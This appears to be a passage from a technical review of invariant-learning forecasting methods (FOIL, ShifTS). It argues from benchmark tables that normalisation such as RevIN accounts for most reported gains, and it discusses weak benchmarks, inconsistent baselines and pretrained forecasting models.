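The largest and smallest gains are both on the first temperature series, so the gain depends heavily on the network. PatchTST already normalises each window, whereas Informer and Crossformer don't. Since FOIL's implementation includes RevIN, the first two columns compare a network with both FOIL and RevIN to one with neither. *APT* (2025), which compares normalisation methods, notes that Informer is the only network in its tests without a built-in version of RevIN.

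### How much normalisation contributes

Liu and colleagues also compared FOIL with other methods, using Informer and a single horizon for each dataset. The data have no environment labels, so they gave IRM equal stretches of time as environments. These are the squared errors:

| Method | Exchange rates | Influenza | Temperature, first | Temperature, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
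| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM with RevIN | 0.160 | 1.328 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
| EIIL with RevIN | 0.170 | 1.205 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |
| RevIN's share of FOIL's reduction | 95% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

On influenza, RevIN lowers the error by 2.62 and FOIL lowers it by 2.93, so RevIN alone achieves about 90% of FOIL's reduction. FOIL adds a smaller but nontrivial improvement, with errors 11% to 22% below RevIN's.

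Ordinary invariant learning helps less. IRM lowers the error by 1% to 5% when added to RevIN. EIIL lowers it by about 10% on the influenza data and the first temperature series, but raises it by 45% on the second temperature series.

Liu and colleagues give the influenza column's horizon as 16 weeks, but its ERM error of 3.974 is their main result for 12 weeks. Their main result for 16 weeks is 4.187. FOIL's squared error in this column does match 16 weeks. Replacing the mistaken figure with 4.187 hardly changes RevIN's share, which stays at 90%.

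Two more discrepancies have a larger effect on FOIL's lead. In the main results for the same horizon, its error is 0.142 rather than 0.136 on exchange rates, and 0.222 rather than 0.210 on the second temperature series. These higher errors reduce its advantage over the best competing method from about 10% to 6% on exchange rates and 5% on the temperatures.

### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues removed the parts of FOIL one by one to see which mattered. Removing the surrogate loss, which compares only the shapes of the forecast and the outcome, reduced forecasting accuracy the most. They take this as evidence that the loss reduces the influence of unobserved variables.

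Another possible explanation is that the surrogate loss weights windows more equally. Berthelier and colleagues measured a similar effect without trying to handle unobserved variables. They trained PatchTST with RevIN, computing the loss either in the original units or on standardised values. Standardising the loss lowered the error by 29% to 43% on electricity data, but by less than 4% on solar power and traffic. The gain on electricity is larger than the 11% to 22% that FOIL adds to RevIN with Informer. Electricity customers differ hugely in scale, so the effect on a single influenza series could be much smaller. Testing a version of FOIL that standardises the loss with the lookback window, and so leaves in the effect of U, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

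When FOIL inferred environments without the vote among neighbouring windows, it did worse on every dataset than a version with a single environment, which has no invariance penalty. Liu and colleagues conclude that preserving the order of the data is important. The result also means that badly inferred environments are worse than none, as one would expect if the split follows noise. The full method did better than either version, so environments inferred with voting appear to help.

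With two environments on the influenza data, FOIL mostly separated winter from summer. The H1N1 pandemic, from April 2009 to August 2010, contributed more to the winter environment. Liu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the environments are meaningful. The split looks sensible, but it could also appear if the environments only reflected whether cases rose or fell, because cases usually fall over a 16-week horizon that starts in winter and rise over one that starts in summer. An experiment that used the calendar to define the environments by season would show whether inferring them gives better forecasts.

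### ShifTS: predicting the missing inputs

ShifTS, the later method by Zhao and colleagues, tries to add missing information by predicting a surrogate feature built from the other variables. During training it works as follows:

1. Normalise the lookback window with RevIN.
2. Build the surrogate feature as a weighted sum of overlapping stretches of the other variables, each as long as the horizon, taken from the lookback window and the horizon.
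3. Train a network to predict both the surrogate feature and the target from the lookback window.
4. Let a small second network turn the predicted surrogate feature into a correction, and add this to the forecast of the target.
5. Restore the original level and spread.

The horizon is unknown when the model is in use, so step 2 is skipped and the model relies on its prediction of the surrogate feature.

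Zhao and colleagues intend the weights to pick out patterns with a stable relation to the target, but in the published algorithm the weights affect only the loss for predicting the surrogate feature. This weighting directly rewards patterns that are easy to predict from the lookback window, whether or not they matter for the target. The target can influence the weights only indirectly, because the same network predicts both the target and the surrogate feature.

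The table gives average squared errors with Crossformer. The horizons are 24 to 60 weeks for influenza and 96 to 720 steps for the other data. SAN is a normalisation method that cuts the window into slices and predicts the mean and spread of future slices from those of past slices.

| Method | Exchange rates | Influenza | Temperature, first | Temperature, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.819 | 3.705 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
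| IRM | 0.846 | 2.248 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| RevIN | 0.475 | 0.815 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| SAN | 0.415 | 0.757 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| FOIL | 0.497 | 0.735 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
| ShifTS | 0.470 | 0.668 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Most of the improvement again comes from normalisation, with RevIN alone achieving 95% to 99% of the reduction in error from ERM to ShifTS. ShifTS improves on RevIN by 18% on influenza, but by only 1% on exchange rates.

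FOIL looks weaker here than in its own paper. Its error is 10% lower than RevIN's on influenza, 5% lower on the first temperature series, about the same on the second, and 5% higher on exchange rates. FOIL itself did not get worse on exchange rates or either temperature series, where its averages equal those of the Crossformer results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. That paper tested RevIN only with Informer, so it could not show that RevIN does about as well as FOIL with Crossformer on two of these datasets.

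On exchange rates, SAN beats both FOIL and ShifTS. Replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowers the error to 0.407, 2% lower than with SAN alone. On these data, a better way of predicting the level therefore reduced the error more than the search for stable patterns did.

With iTransformer, a newer network that normalises its inputs, ShifTS lowered the average error by about 5% on the temperature data and by 14% to 15% on influenza and exchange rates. Zhao and colleagues also found that ShifTS helped more on datasets where the other variables shared more information with the target during the horizon. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the lookback window can predict that information. They left out traffic, electricity and weather data because those series change little over time, so the experiments provide little evidence about how ShifTS performs on such data.

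### Small datasets and unstable baselines

Because their test windows overlap, these experiments provide much less independent evidence than the number of results implies. *Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) describes the usual influenza dataset as 966 weeks long, with 170 test windows. At a horizon of 24 weeks, those windows cover only 193 weeks, enough for eight forecasts that don't overlap. At 60 weeks, only three fit. The exchange-rate test data cover about 1,500 days, enough for two separate 720-day forecasts. *Fidel-TS* (2025) warns that gains on such small benchmarks may not be statistically significant.

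A single event can also dominate the influenza results. Liu and colleagues attribute FOIL's large gains there to severe shifts in the test data, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. A method that handles the pandemic well may not handle other disruptions.

The errors of the ordinary models are erratic too. PatchTST without FOIL had a squared error of 1.043 when predicting four weeks of influenza and 0.638 when predicting eight, although the longer task should be harder. Results for the same network also differ between the two papers:

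| Network without FOIL or ShifTS | FOIL paper | ShifTS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Crossformer, exchange rates, 336 days | 2.158 | 1.078 |
| PatchTST, exchange rates, 192 days | 0.364 | 0.247 |
| PatchTST, influenza, 24 weeks | 1.072 | 0.772 |

FOIL's error in the last of these tests was 0.663, 38% below the first baseline but only 14% below the second. This difference between baselines is as large as many of the gains on PatchTST, and averaging three runs is unlikely to remove it.

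Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, left the influenza and exchange-rate data out of their main comparison because they consider both poor benchmarks. They also report that researchers in the field often choose settings by looking at the test data. On the seven datasets they kept, a simple network was the best of three models in 19 of 28 tests. To compete on the transformer temperatures, it needed a form of normalisation that subtracts the window's average and adds it back at the end.

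Neither the FOIL paper nor the ShifTS paper compares its exchange-rate forecasts with the simplest alternative, predicting that the rate will not change. This no-change forecast is hard to beat. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), only linear regression did significantly better than it on the rate between the Canadian and US dollars, and the advantage was modest. In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026), no machine-learning model did better than the no-change forecast.

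A random walk, in which every daily change is independent of the past, shows why normalisation helps so much here. Suppose each change has mean zero and variance 1. The no-change forecast then has an expected squared error of h after h days, or 48.5 on average over a horizon of 96 days. Predicting the mean of the last 96 days instead adds

$$\frac{(96-1)(2\times96-1)}{6\times96}\approx31.5,$$

which brings the average to 80. A model that predicts the average of its training data does far worse once the rate has moved a long way from that average. RevIN makes the recent mean the starting point, so a network can improve greatly on ERM and still lose to the no-change forecast.

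The most important gap in the experiments is that they don't show why FOIL improved forecasts. FOIL is supposed to reduce the influence of unobserved core variables, but neither paper measures such a variable or varies one in a simulation. A more direct test would remove a known cause from the data, as Bellot and van der Schaar did with patients' ages, and check whether FOIL's advantage grows when the distribution of that cause changes.

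Independent tests of FOIL are hard to find, and both papers come from the same group at Georgia Tech. The nearest outside evidence is *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers forecasting for physical systems such as reacting and diffusing chemicals. The paper reports that a model trained with an objective favouring equal errors across environments forecasts better than existing methods under conditions absent from training. But the model receives the physical parameters that differ between environments as inputs, so the result is little evidence about unobserved causes.

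### Pretrained forecasting models

Since these experiments, much of the field has moved to pretrained models, which train on large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural baseline on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. *TS-ICL* (2026) omits ordinary supervised models from its comparisons because pretrained models generally outperform them. A gain over Informer or Crossformer is therefore weak evidence that a method is useful today. Old benchmarks are also an unreliable test of pretrained models, whose training data may include the test series.

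Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test of influenza forecasting in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*. They point out that the usual benchmark is a single national series with horizons of 24 to 60 weeks, whereas health agencies need forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They compared 17 models at the shorter horizons, using about twenty years of data from ten American regions. Their own model, which combines several pretrained forecasters, performed best. Pretraining helped most three and four weeks ahead, particularly when the training data came from a related process such as influenza hospitalisations. Hospital data improved some forecasts when added as an input, which supports collecting proxies for what the main series leaves out.

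Other researchers try to infer the missing variables from the series itself. *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) proves that four consecutive observations can be enough to identify the hidden variables behind a shift. The proof requires those variables to affect the data in sufficiently distinct ways, so it doesn't apply to an event that hasn't begun.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem of changing relations. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in road traffic data. Both models normalise their inputs, so for any a > 0 and any b they satisfy

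$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b,$$

apart from rounding. If traffic doubles everywhere, the forecasts double too, and the relative error doesn't change. In seven of the nine tests, the shift left the models' errors the same or lower.

The worst failure was on San Diego traffic counts, where the models' errors were up to 29% higher at weekends than on weekdays, although the distribution of the counts changed less than in the other two San Diego tests. Traffic follows a different daily pattern at weekends, which normalisation can't correct for. The models' input was 512 readings taken 15 minutes apart, covering just over five days, so on a Saturday it included almost nothing from the previous weekend.

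The missing information here is the day of the week, which anyone can look up. Bishi and colleagues first tried to adapt a model to the new data without labels, but this did not fix the weekend forecasts. They then chose between forecasts according to the date and time, and the average weekend error fell to 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Networks trained specifically on the San Diego data did even better.
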